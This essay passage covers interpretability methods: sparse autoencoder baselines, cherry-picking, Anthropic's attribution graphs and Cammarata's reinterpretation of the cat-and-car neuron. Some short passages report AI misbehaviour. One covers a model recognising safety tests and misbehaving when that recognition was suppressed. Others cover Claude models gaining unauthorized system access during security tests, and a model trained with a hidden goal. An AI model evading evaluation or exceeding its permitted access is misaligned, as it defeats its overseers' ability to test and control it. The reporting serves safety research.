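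The researchers conclude that these baselines match fully trained autoencoders. This is nearly right for the soft-frozen version. Its labels correctly sorted 88% of test passages, against 90% for the trained version, and it was about as good for editing one fact, such as moving Paris to Japan, without disturbing others. The more fully random versions did clearly worse on some tests. The editing score was 0.57 to 0.62 with fixed directions, compared with about 0.73 for the trained version. When the researchers fixed what activates each feature, only about 30% of features had labels that were right more than 70% of the time.

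"Soft-frozen" directions are also less random than the name suggests. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, so up to 36% of its squared length can be learned. This leaves plenty of room for learning in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions are almost at right angles. The result is still a reason not to treat a label accuracy of 90% as proof that an autoencoder has found the network's own features, since one that had to stay close to random directions got 88%.

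Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of four designs reproduced 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth design found 43%. When all the features were equally common, the fourth design found 99.9%, while one of the others found three of the 3,200. Reproducing the data accurately is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. The researchers present these results as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method.

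### A reading with a stated population and unit

*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) proposed a way to turn interpretations of neurons into measurements. To find the neurons that respond to a "for" loop in Python, a program generates hundreds of short code snippets with such loops. It samples everything else, such as variable names and nesting, at the rates found in a large collection of real code. A second set uses the word "for" in other roles, such as in a comment. Each neuron's score is the difference between its average activation on the two sets, divided by how much its activation normally varies. The program then redraws both sets with new surrounding code to see how much the scores change.

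Nine checks come first. Two are null controls that the method has to pass, and the other seven only limit what a researcher may conclude. One of the null controls shuffles the labels of the two sets. In a 1.5-billion-parameter code model, the real readings were typically about 11 times as large as nearly all the shuffled ones.

Wilam listed the 5% of neurons with the largest readings for each piece of Python grammar, in both the trained model and an untrained copy. Lists from two separate draws overlapped by about 84% in the trained model and 28% in the untrained one. The 28% is a fairer baseline than the 5% overlap expected between two random lists. Switching off the listed neurons also harmed the trained model's predictions more than switching off a random set of the same size, for 14 of the 16 constructs that could be tested this way.

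The readings still depend on the mixture of code. Changing the mixture typically changed them more than twice as much as drawing a new sample did, so they hold only for the population that Wilam declared, much as neuron 221's meaning held only for one collection of sentences. The method also needs somebody to name a concept beforehand, whereas a sparse autoencoder can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. Wilam regards the two methods as complementary.

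### Why the selection rule has to come first

All these remedies assume that the reader knows how the examples were chosen. Work on counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have had to be different for a model to give another answer, suggests that this is very hard to check afterwards. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals et al., 2026) points out that one decision usually has many such explanations, and says a provider is cherry-picking when it gives one that is not the best by its own rule.

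In one example, a bank refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 and has a temporary job. The bank's rule is to report the explanation that changes the fewest facts, so it should tell her that she would have got the loan as a man earning €28,000. To avoid telling her this, the bank looks through the candidate explanations and announces a different rule, which picks the smallest overall distance after putting all the facts on a common scale. The new rule selects the explanation that she needed €26,000, a permanent job and one more year of age, with a distance of 1.025 against 1.044. Both rules are defensible, and an auditor who knows only the second will find that the bank followed it.

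Hinns and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could detect cherry-picking from the quality of the explanations. This was often impossible, even with full access to the procedure, because ordinary variation between explanations was larger than the effect of cherry-picking. They recommend standardizing the procedure in advance instead of trying to detect cherry-picking afterward.

Their experiments did not involve feature pages, but a researcher with a sparse autoencoder has at least as much freedom. They can choose the layer, the number of features, the text, the score that counts as readable and which rare features to leave out. Each choice may be sensible, but readers can't tell from a finished figure whether the researcher made it before or after seeing the results. Even "we chose twenty features at random" doesn't rule out selection. If 90% of features are readable, somebody who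 kept drawing new sets of twenty would need about eight sets on average to get one in which every feature was readable. Naming the random seed in advance would prevent this.

Another remedy is to publish all the features. Bricken and colleagues put the features of 90 autoencoders online, where readers can sort them randomly and judge a sample for themselves. Authors can still choose flattering examples for the article, but readers can check that choice much more easily.

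### Judging the method by its uses

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority in 2025, after spending much of 2024 on them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team had measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations with few active features, and had learned little about whether they were useful. The team learned more from concrete tasks, such as testing its prediction that classifiers built on these features would work better on unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false.

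*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) draws on a case from Anthropic in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misbehavior on a set of safety tests, partly because it could recognize that they were tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simpler method, but the DeepMind team still recommends them for exploring a model when nobody knows what to look for.

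Testing whether features are useful avoids some of the problems with scoring labels, because a convincing page of examples doesn't count unless it helps someone do the task. The DeepMind team's examples include a game in which researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and others, who don't know the goal, try to find it. The game has a right answer, but players could find it using one good feature even if most of the labels they read were wrong, and a correct label might not help with any task people have tried. The DeepMind team also warns that researchers can overfit to a task, for example by building a lie detector that catches only models that openly admit they are about to lie.

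## Attribution graphs of a language model's computation

Attribution graphs are meant to show how a model gets from a question to an answer, one prompt at a time. Feature labels alone would not explain this, even if every label were correct. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic set out the method in *Circuit Tracing*. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published the same day. Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model first works out that Dallas is in Texas or has memorized an answer to sentences like this one.

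### A readable substitute

Language models alternate between attention, which moves information from one token to another, and MLP blocks, which process the information at each token. Because many neurons in the MLP blocks seemed polysemantic, Ameisen and colleagues trained a substitute for the blocks, called a transcoder. It works like a sparse autoencoder, except that it learns to compute a block's output from the block's input instead of copying activations. In their version, each feature takes its input from one layer and can add to the output of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

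The substitute is far from perfect. In a smaller research model with 18 layers, Ameisen and colleagues swapped the MLP blocks for a transcoder and found that the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. (They tested only tokens that the model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which makes the test harder.)

To study one prompt, researchers correct the substitute model by adding back whatever the transcoder got wrong at each step. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which nobody can interpret. The researchers also fix attention at its values from the original model. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but this isn't evidence for the features, because the error nodes would make the outputs match however bad the transcoder was.

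### From contributions to boxes

Holding attention and the errors fixed makes the arithmetic simple. The contribution of one feature, s, to a later feature, t, is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection on this prompt. Suppose a Dallas feature has an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.6 to a Texas feature, so it contributes 3. If a feature for the word "state" contributes 1 and an error node contributes −0.4, the total is 3.6, and the Texas feature is active if that exceeds its threshold.

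Even a short prompt can produce millions of such connections, so a program prunes them. It first turns each contribution into a share of the target's input, ignoring signs. In the example Dallas supplies 3 out of 4.4, or 68%. Shares multiply along a path. If Texas supplies half the input to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", and this feature supplies 40% of the input to the answer, the influence of Dallas by that route is 0.68 × 0.5 × 0.4, or about 14%. With all the shares in a matrix A, the sum over paths of every length is

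B = A + A² + A³ + …

The program keeps the most influential nodes until they account for about 80% of the influence on the answer, and then the connections that account for about 98% of what remains. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary and say they picked them by hand to get a graph of manageable size. The choice makes a large difference, as the figures below show for a prompt that asks for an acronym. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for.

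| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Other groups prune differently. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) keeps the connections that account for 95% of the effect. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) considers only the 7,500 most influential features from the start, partly because larger graphs don't fit well in memory.

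A person then names the remaining features, mostly by reading passages that activate them. This step is error-prone even for arithmetic, where Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They had thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it detected additions of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. They suspect their labels for vaguer subjects, such as refusals, are worse.

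Finally, the researchers put features with similar roles into groups, which become the boxes in the published diagram. They tried to automate this, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. Some grouping seems necessary. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve, so a box called "say 'during'" would describe something that no single feature does. But grouping can also hide a feature that fits poorly with the rest. One box in a graph about Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name.

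### From Dallas to Austin

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, the main boxes are "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Arrows lead from "Dallas" to "Texas" and from "capital" to "say a capital", and both routes end at "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model reasons in two steps here, although it also uses a shortcut. People had to make choices at every stage of producing the graph.

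| Stage | What the researchers chose |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The sentence, and the word to trace back from |
| Substitute | The type of transcoder, its size and how few features it may use |
| Attention | To hold it fixed instead of explaining it |
| Pruning | How much influence to keep |
| Names | What each feature stands for |
| Boxes | Which features belong together, and which groups to show |
| Test | Which groups to change, how strongly and in which layers |

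The second choice affects how the picture looks, which readers could easily miss. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for at most a few hundred active features because early trials suggested that this made the graphs readable. A graph's readability is therefore weaker evidence that the model's own computation is simple.

The type of transcoder also affects how many steps appear in the graph. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer has a path through seven features that all represent Copenhagen. A graph made with a cross-layer transcoder merges them into features in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues prefer the cross-layer graph because it is easier to read, but they acknowledge that Copenhagen and Denmark features may reinforce one another in the model, and that the simpler graph would hide this interaction. So "two steps" fairly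 describes the diagram's logic, but we can't use it to count stages in the network.

### Changing a group and reading the answer

The graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original. They had named and grouped the features before measuring the effects, so they could not regroup them to fit the results. When they suppressed the "Dallas" group, the "Texas" features became less active, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "capital", "say a capital" weakened while "Texas" stayed about the same. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

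In the most informative test, they ran the same analysis on a prompt about Oakland and found a group of California features. When they then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California features in their place, the model answered "Sacramento".

If the later layers had merely stored a link between Dallas and Austin, that answer would be very unlikely, so the likelihood ratio strongly favors the claim that they can combine a state with a request for its capital. It is lower for the claim that the model mainly did this on the original prompt. A model that normally relied on the shortcut might also answer "Sacramento" if somebody suppressed Texas and pushed California hard enough. (Replacing Texas with something other than a US state sometimes took a stronger push, perhaps because such features fit less naturally into this computation.)

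The researchers also had to choose how strongly to intervene. Setting a group of features to zero often changed the answer too little, so they set it to a negative multiple of its original activation, a state the model would not normally reach. When they added a feature, they often set its activation well above its usual level. Ameisen and colleagues call these strengths "somewhat ad-hoc" and suspect they need to overcompensate because their features capture only part of each mechanism. That may be right, but many directions will change a model's answer if pushed hard enough. A useful null control would push unrelated groups just as hard and count how often the answer changes in a way that seems to make sense.

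They also typically tried the intervention over several ranges of layers and reported the range with the largest effect. This makes a striking result more likely even if the mechanism is weak, just as trying several analyses does in a brain-imaging laboratory.

Some confirmations are almost automatic. If the researchers suppress "Dallas" and hold attention fixed, the direct effect on "Texas" follows from the same weights they used to draw the arrow. Ameisen and colleagues say these direct effects are "nearly forced" to agree with the graph, and in some layers they are guaranteed to. The real test is what happens later in the computation, such as whether "say Austin" weakens and what the model answers. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give the most weight to the model's output.

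An arithmetic example from Ameisen and colleagues shows how easily a plausible explanation can fit one result. The model normally answers 95 to 36 + 59. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, it answered 98, as if it had added the 9 to itself. A figure showing only that result would have been very persuasive. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. They report both results and warn against reading much into the first.

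They also ran broader tests that did not depend on a chosen interpretation. On 20 prompts, they switched off every feature in the graph and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, though the automatic direct effects probably account for part of it. In another test, they disturbed the 18-layer model and its substitute in the same way. The resulting changes were fairly similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but diverged considerably over further layers. The largest transcoders seemed slightly worse on this test, even though they copy the original model's activations better.

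These results support the graphs as rough descriptions of which groups matter and in which direction. They fall well short of establishing explanatory faithfulness, which would also require the intermediate values to match.

### What the graph leaves out

Error nodes have no incoming arrows, so a path traced backward stops when it reaches one. The 18-layer model completes the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". Of the influence on this answer, 61% began with the words of the prompt and 39% began at error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% began with the words of the prompt.

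Sometimes a graph has too many error nodes to explain the model's behavior. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software, using scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not find out what had triggered the refusal. Transcoders are likely to do badly on text unlike their training data, and people who try to trick a model often write such text.

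Fixed attention causes a different kind of failure. The model was asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, and it chose B. The graph traces this answer to features for tokens that follow "(b)". That is true, but it doesn't explain how the model picked out the right option, because the model did so with attention, which the method takes as given. Ameisen and colleagues had to look for the mechanism by hand and understood it only in part. They found many cases in which this limitation made the graph "essentially useless".

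A graph also shows only active features, although an inactive one may be needed to explain an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and the name of a well-known person suppresses them. To explain why the model invents a fact about somebody, we have to know why those features were inactive. The researchers could see the suppression only by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

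The published diagram shows only the parts of the graph that the researchers found interesting. It leaves out dull but necessary features, such as those that detect a math problem, so the researchers chose not to measure how much of the answer the parts shown explain.

### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published examples as success cases and "undoubtedly a biased sample", and say that even these reveal only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They offer the examples as existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in at least one context.

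Most figures in this field lack a statement like this. It tells readers roughly how many attempts the examples were chosen from, and it means the Dallas diagram can't be evidence of how the model usually answers questions. In another well-known example, the model chose "rabbit" as a rhyme before it started writing the line that ends with it. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They could not tell whether the model plans only some of the time or their transcoder missed the features in the other poems.

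But "a quarter" is an estimate of how often the researchers were satisfied, which may differ from how often they were right. As the experiments on irrelevant neuroscience showed, people can find an explanation satisfying for bad reasons. The figure also depends on which prompts the researchers tried. Ameisen and colleagues do publish a random sample of graphs from their test set, so readers can look at some that nobody picked for being interesting.

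### Graphs built by other groups

In May 2025 Anthropic released software for making these graphs on models that anyone can download (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Neuronpedia, the website that hosts the graphs, later published replications and extensions by researchers from five organizations, including Anthropic, so this was not a fully independent check.

Arora and colleagues traced the Dallas question in a different model, Llama 3.1 8B. They used the model's own neurons instead of a transcoder, so they had no error nodes. They kept the 257 neurons with the highest attribution and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These 23 fell into six groups that matched Anthropic's. The match is less striking than they say, because they knew the six groups beforehand and set aside 91% of the neurons. To test how strong this evidence is, someone could search the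 neurons from an unrelated prompt for the same six themes.

Their interventions are better evidence. They multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4, chosen separately for each group. Five of the six interventions changed the model's top answer as expected. Suppressing "Texas", for example, produced the capitals of other states. Intervening on the "state" group did not change the top answer, which shows that a box can appear in a plausible diagram without having a noticeable effect on the answer. Perhaps the model doesn't need the "state" group because "Dallas" and "capital" may be enough to determine the answer.

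They then took the most influential neuron from "say a capital" and varied its strength on all 50 questions in their dataset. On most of them, changing this one neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". Because they tested every question the same way, this is much better evidence than a single diagram that the neuron has a regular role.

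Arora and colleagues also scored whole circuits, where a circuit is the set of neurons that they think produces a behavior. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are". If m is how strongly the model prefers the right form, then

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m_circuit is the score with every neuron outside the circuit held at its average activation, m_none is the score with every neuron held at its average, and m_full is the score of the intact model. If m_full is 4, m_circuit is 3.6 and m_none is 0, the faithfulness is 0.9. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but holds the circuit's neurons at their averages and leaves the rest intact, so a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. (Anthropic's measure of the same name is unrelated.) About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect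 scores on sentences that the researchers had not used to find them. Both measures assess only the model's output, not the steps that lead to it.

Ameisen and colleagues found transcoders much better than neurons on all their measures. Arora and colleagues object that Ameisen's team first discarded all but the most active neurons and never ran the tracing method on the full set. Cammarata objects more broadly that approaches that train a second model usually ignore the original network.

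The method has also spread to other kinds of model, with mixed results. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces image generators and repeats its main experiments on two further models. Both findings held in one, but in the other, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, only the direction of the effects held. One experiment changed a color that the model tends to give an object. Features chosen from the graph changed the color more reliably and with less damage than features that were merely active together, but they still destroyed a third of the objects. Comparing against a simpler way of choosing features is valuable because it tests whether the graph contributed anything.

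Researchers have made less progress in removing human judgment from the last steps. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a less manual way to group features. It also cites a study by Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen, who based their search for planned rhymes on two testable conditions: a feature must represent the word before the model writes it, and must affect whether the model writes it. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from the graph.

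*Certified Circuits* (2026) deals with another worry, that a slightly different set of examples would have given a different circuit. The method searches for the circuit many times, each time with some examples randomly deleted. It keeps or rejects a component only if the searches agree clearly enough, and otherwise abstains. The result provably stays the same if up to a certain number of examples are added or removed. The certified circuits were also smaller and worked better on unfamiliar data.

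A certificate of this kind would have helped with neuron 221 in BERT, whose meaning changed between collections of sentences, but only if the collections differed by no more than the permitted number of examples. It can't show that a circuit is correct, because artifacts can also be consistent, as mesosomes were across samples of fixed bacteria. The guarantee also doesn't carry over directly to a graph of a single prompt, which has no set of examples to vary.

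### Explaining an incident

By the end of 2026, Anthropic had a more urgent use for explanations of single cases. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that the team had long aimed mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but over the past year had shifted towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Another is the need for "forensic investigation, root-cause analysis, and legible public communication" when a model misbehaves.

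Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests, after a misconfiguration had given them internet access. In a fourth incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online. Anthropic blamed its own operational security and two problems with the models, one of which was motivated reasoning.

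"Motivated reasoning" is a claim about what happened inside the model. A transcript may be about as consistent with an honest mistake, so evidence from the model's activations could be very useful. For example, if investigators found features for "this system is real" active just before a break-in, they could strengthen those features, rerun the step and see whether the model stopped. An attribution graph suits this task in one respect, because the question is about a single case and the case doesn't have to be typical.

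In other respects, an incident is hard to explain. Researchers could choose the Dallas example because its graph was clear, but they would have to explain whichever incident occurred. If the 2025 success rate held, most attempts would produce no satisfying explanation. Error nodes and missing attention would probably do the most harm in long transcripts full of unusual text. The public would also see only the simplified diagram. To judge it, readers would need to know how many steps of the transcript the investigators had tried to trace and what happened with the attempts not shown.

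Anthropic said it planned to work with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, on an independent review of the incidents. Outside researchers can rerun a graph of Llama and change any group in it, but they can't do this with Claude unless Anthropic gives them access to its activations. Without that access, a reviewer could read a diagram of an incident but couldn't test it.

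## The cat-and-car neuron, 2020 to 2026

Anthropic's researchers trained transcoders because many individual neurons seemed too tangled to interpret. Two pictures from 2020 did much to spread that belief. One showed a neuron that responded to both cats and cars, and the other showed a circuit that seemed to store information about cars in dog-detecting neurons. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped publish both, wrote that he and his colleagues had misread them.

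### The neuron and the circuit

Chris Olah and colleagues published the pictures of the cat-and-car neuron in *Zoom In*, an essay that argued for studying networks one neuron and one connection at a time. They mainly studied the image classifier InceptionV1. Many of its neurons, such as those that detect curves, suited this approach, but neuron 4e:55 did not, because it responded strongly to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which had no obvious feature in common.

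The circuit began with a neuron that detected cars. In the next layer, the car signal seemed to spread over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. Olah and Cammarata thought the network might be saving space. Suppose that each of three neurons outputs 1 for a different breed of dog, and that a car makes all three output 1. A later neuron could then compute

car = max(0, D₁ + D₂ + D₃ − 2)

The later neuron outputs 1 for a car and 0 for any one or two of the breeds, so three neurons can represent four concepts. The scheme fails when all three breeds appear together, because the later neuron then incorrectly indicates a car.

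### Superposition

Superposition generalizes this idea. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept has its own direction and the directions overlap slightly. According to *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability*, the overlap should cause interference, but the network can still perform as well if each concept is rarely active.

For example, a network can store three concepts in two numbers by giving them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point to the corners of a triangle. It stores an input by adding up the directions of the concepts present. To read a concept back, it multiplies each stored number by the matching number in that concept's direction, adds the products, and sets the sum to zero if it is negative.

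| Concepts present | Stored numbers | What the network reads back |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| Second | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

The network makes a mistake only when concepts appear together in an input. If each of the three concepts is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more appear together in about 0.03% of inputs. Longer lists of numbers have room for many more directions that are almost at right angles to each other.

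Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2022 that training can produce such arrangements. They trained toy networks to compress a list of artificial features into a narrower layer and then rebuild it. When the features were rarely active, the networks stored more of them than the layer had numbers, sometimes in triangles like the one above. When the features were often active, the networks kept the most important ones and dropped the rest. This is good evidence that superposition is possible, but the researchers had designed the task so that superposition would improve performance. In their main experiments, the narrow layer also only stored features, whereas the main job of neurons is to compute with them.

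Sparse autoencoders provided further evidence. For instance, Bricken and colleagues found an Arabic feature that had no counterpart among the model's 512 neurons. But an autoencoder built to find thousands of directions will find that many, and random networks also yield features that get good labels.

The theory mattered because it discouraged people from studying neurons. If a network puts two concepts in the same neuron only because they don't interfere, it could have paired concepts in many other ways that would have worked just as well. Researchers would then learn almost nothing from what a neuron responds to, and they would have to unfold the network before they could study it.

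Neuron 4e:55 was weak evidence for superposition, even if it did respond to several unrelated things. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. In one of them, the network has enough room for every concept, but its directions don't line up with single neurons. Suppose one neuron outputs cat + car and another outputs cat − car. The first responds to both cats and cars, but the network has two neurons for two concepts, and adding or subtracting their outputs recovers each concept exactly. A picture of the first neuron would look the same with or without superposition, so its likelihood ratio for superposition over this alternative is about 1.

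### One circuit

The circuit was better evidence, because it seemed to show a concept going from having its own neuron to sharing neurons with other concepts. In his essay, which he calls informal and a working hypothesis, Cammarata says of the circuit, "It was the only one we showed, and the only one I ever saw." As far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit that shows this pattern.

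One genuine case would still prove that networks can do this, but readers of *Zoom In* had no count of the circuits that the researchers had looked through. Such a count might have reversed the lesson. If a tenth of all circuits had this shape and the researchers had inspected 50, the chance of finding at most one would have been about 3%. (Both numbers are invented.)

Cammarata now doubts that it was a real case. If the network were storing the car signal among the dog neurons, some later neuron should recombine them to recover it, as in the formula above. He says that nothing uses that combination. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese press account of the essay, describes how Cammarata's team used AI agents to trace gradients through the circuit and cut parts of it. The team concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera.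 A car seen from the front fits that description, so its signal passes through these neurons to the circuits for both cars and dogs.

In both readings, later car neurons receive a signal through neurons that also respond to dogs, but the readings differ on what that signal means. In the new reading it means "facing forward", which a car neuron can combine with other clues such as wheels, and it should be just as strong for other symmetrical objects seen from the front. In the old reading, the right mixture of the dog neurons means "car" by itself. Cutting connections can distinguish the two readings and a picture of the neurons cannot, so this part of the essay rests on the right kind of evidence, though it concerns only one circuit.

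### V shapes

According to 高, Cammarata's team found that neuron 4e:55 detects V shapes. Pointed fox faces, flames, the tapering fronts of cars and V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat activate it. Round things, such as balls, wheels and round faces, lower its activation.

Cammarata blames the old reading partly on feature visualization. InceptionV1 learned from ImageNet, which contains many photographs of cats and dogs. A program that searches for the highest activation can therefore add whiskers and fur to its picture, even if the neuron only needs the outline. The same thing happened with the supposed dog neurons, where the program kept getting stuck on dog-like pictures. His team adjusted the penalties so that the generated pictures activated neurons through the same paths in the network as real photographs. They also made pictures of what most strongly suppresses each neuron.

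This diagnosis is plausible, because Geirhos and colleagues had found that ordinary synthetic images reach the last layer of this same network by a different route from photographs. However, steering the program towards the behavior of photographs also adds something to the image, and the new penalties could introduce their own artifacts.

The fireboat is the best evidence for the V shape, because hardly anyone who thought the neuron detected cats and cars would have expected a fireboat. But most photographs contain two edges that meet at an angle, and someone who already believes the V-shape theory can usually find them. Cat legs, which the older descriptions include, may or may not form a V, depending on how the cat stands. Readers of Bolukbasi's sentences sometimes agreed on a pattern even in random sets, and a shape is probably easier to find than a subject.

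A stricter test would use pictures that show a V shape without a cat or car, such as an open pair of scissors, or a cat or car without a visible V. People given only the label "V shape" would predict which pictures activate the neuron. Their predictions should be mostly right if the label is correct and mostly wrong if the neuron detects cats and cars.

InceptionV1 sets negative totals to zero before passing them on, so the neuron's output is zero both for a ball, which pushes its total far below zero, and for a picture that only just fails to activate it. The round shapes help to explain what the neuron is built from, but later layers can't detect them from its output.

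### The messy last layer

Researchers also believed in superposition because they could interpret almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret after some ordinary improvements, with no change to the size of the model or its training data. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small ones, a single neuron covers many kinds of car, while the large ones have separate neurons for particular kinds.

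The comparison uses both a newer network architecture and newer tools for studying it, whereas Nanninga's comparison of fixed and unfixed bacteria was convincing because only the fixative differed. 高 writes that better tools alone make the original InceptionV1 much more readable. But Cammarata says the original architecture still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it, so the messiness people saw before 2020 was partly real. Cammarata disputes the explanation for the mess. He attributes it to the early design learning badly, which made layers overflow and neurons spread into neighboring concepts.

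His team also tried to force superposition to appear. They cut layer 3b of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The signal could not bypass the layer, so if networks combine unrelated concepts when they run out of neurons, this one should have done so. According to 高, all ten neurons were readable and had only become broader. One neuron for curves and rings had replaced ten curve detectors, each for a different angle.

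The layer had only ten neurons, so nobody could have hand-picked these. But it may have been the wrong layer to shrink. Curves and circles appear in most photographs, and the toy networks used superposition only when features were rare. The theory therefore predicts little superposition in an early layer that handles shapes, and the result is weaker evidence against the theory than the 48-fold cut suggests. Shrinking a late layer, where concepts such as particular animals are rare, would be a harder test.

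### What the 90% counts

Cammarata calls the alternative to arbitrary packing recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one thing, then comes to detect related things, and then things related to those. For example, a neuron that detects rapeseed flowers may come to respond to other yellow things, to round things, to a dog in a field of flowers, and eventually to broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would call the neuron polysemantic, even though each step between them makes sense.

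Nearly any two things can be linked by enough sensible steps, so someone who looks afterward for a story joining the flower to the broccoli will probably find one, whether or not the neuron grew that way. Links observed while the neuron grows during training are evidence, because the steps could have happened in a different order.

The figure of 90% comes from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. About another 7% of neuron poles have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Counting poles makes sense for this kind of model, in which a neuron multiplies two numbers that it calculates from its input x:

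activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here g and u are lists of weights, and SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones close to zero. The first factor acts as a gate. If the gate is open at 4, the activation is about 12 when the second factor is 3 and about −12 when the second factor is −3. Both values affect later layers, so a neuron can have one role when its activation is positive and a different one when it is negative.

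But a neuron with two such poles has two jobs, even though each pole counts as having one. If 90% of poles have one main job and the poles are independent, both poles have one main job in 81% of neurons, and in many of those the two jobs may be unrelated. The share of neurons that do only one thing could therefore be far lower than 90% even if the audit is correct.

The figure also depends on how weak an activation one counts. The Trump neuron activates weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with him. Cammarata thinks that weak activations mostly add related things. He says that about 97% of the neurons in the sets he has examined more closely, which he notes are fairly small, are not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations are counted. "Strong" can mean either a fixed share of tokens, such as the top 1%, or activations above a fixed fraction of the neuron's maximum. If a neuron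 exceeds half its maximum on one token in 10,000, its top 1% of tokens is a set a hundred times larger.

Errors can also make neurons look worse than they are. Some apparently unrelated functions of the Titanic neuron turned out to be cases where the next word was "boat", and the tool missed this because it checked only earlier words. This correction is fair, but researchers are more likely to look for one when a neuron seems messy than when it seems clean. Correcting only the failures raises the total even if the successes contain just as many mistakes. Cammarata doesn't think a single score is very important, and says he included a rough number because early reviewers felt lost without one.

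### Descriptions that predict

Some readers called the essay a major moment in the history of science. Nearly four weeks later, Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published the technical companion. Their work on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B tests the claim about neurons more directly.

They divide what a neuron does into modes. Each time the neuron is active, they trace which earlier neurons drove it and how its output affected later ones, then group similar cases. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They state that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

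Under this approach, neurons have most of their effect when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, which supports Cammarata's decision to concentrate on strong activations. By contrast, Oikarinen and Weng found that most of a neuron's effect in an image classifier came from outside the 10% of photographs that activated it most. The networks and the measures both differ, so neither result necessarily holds for other models.

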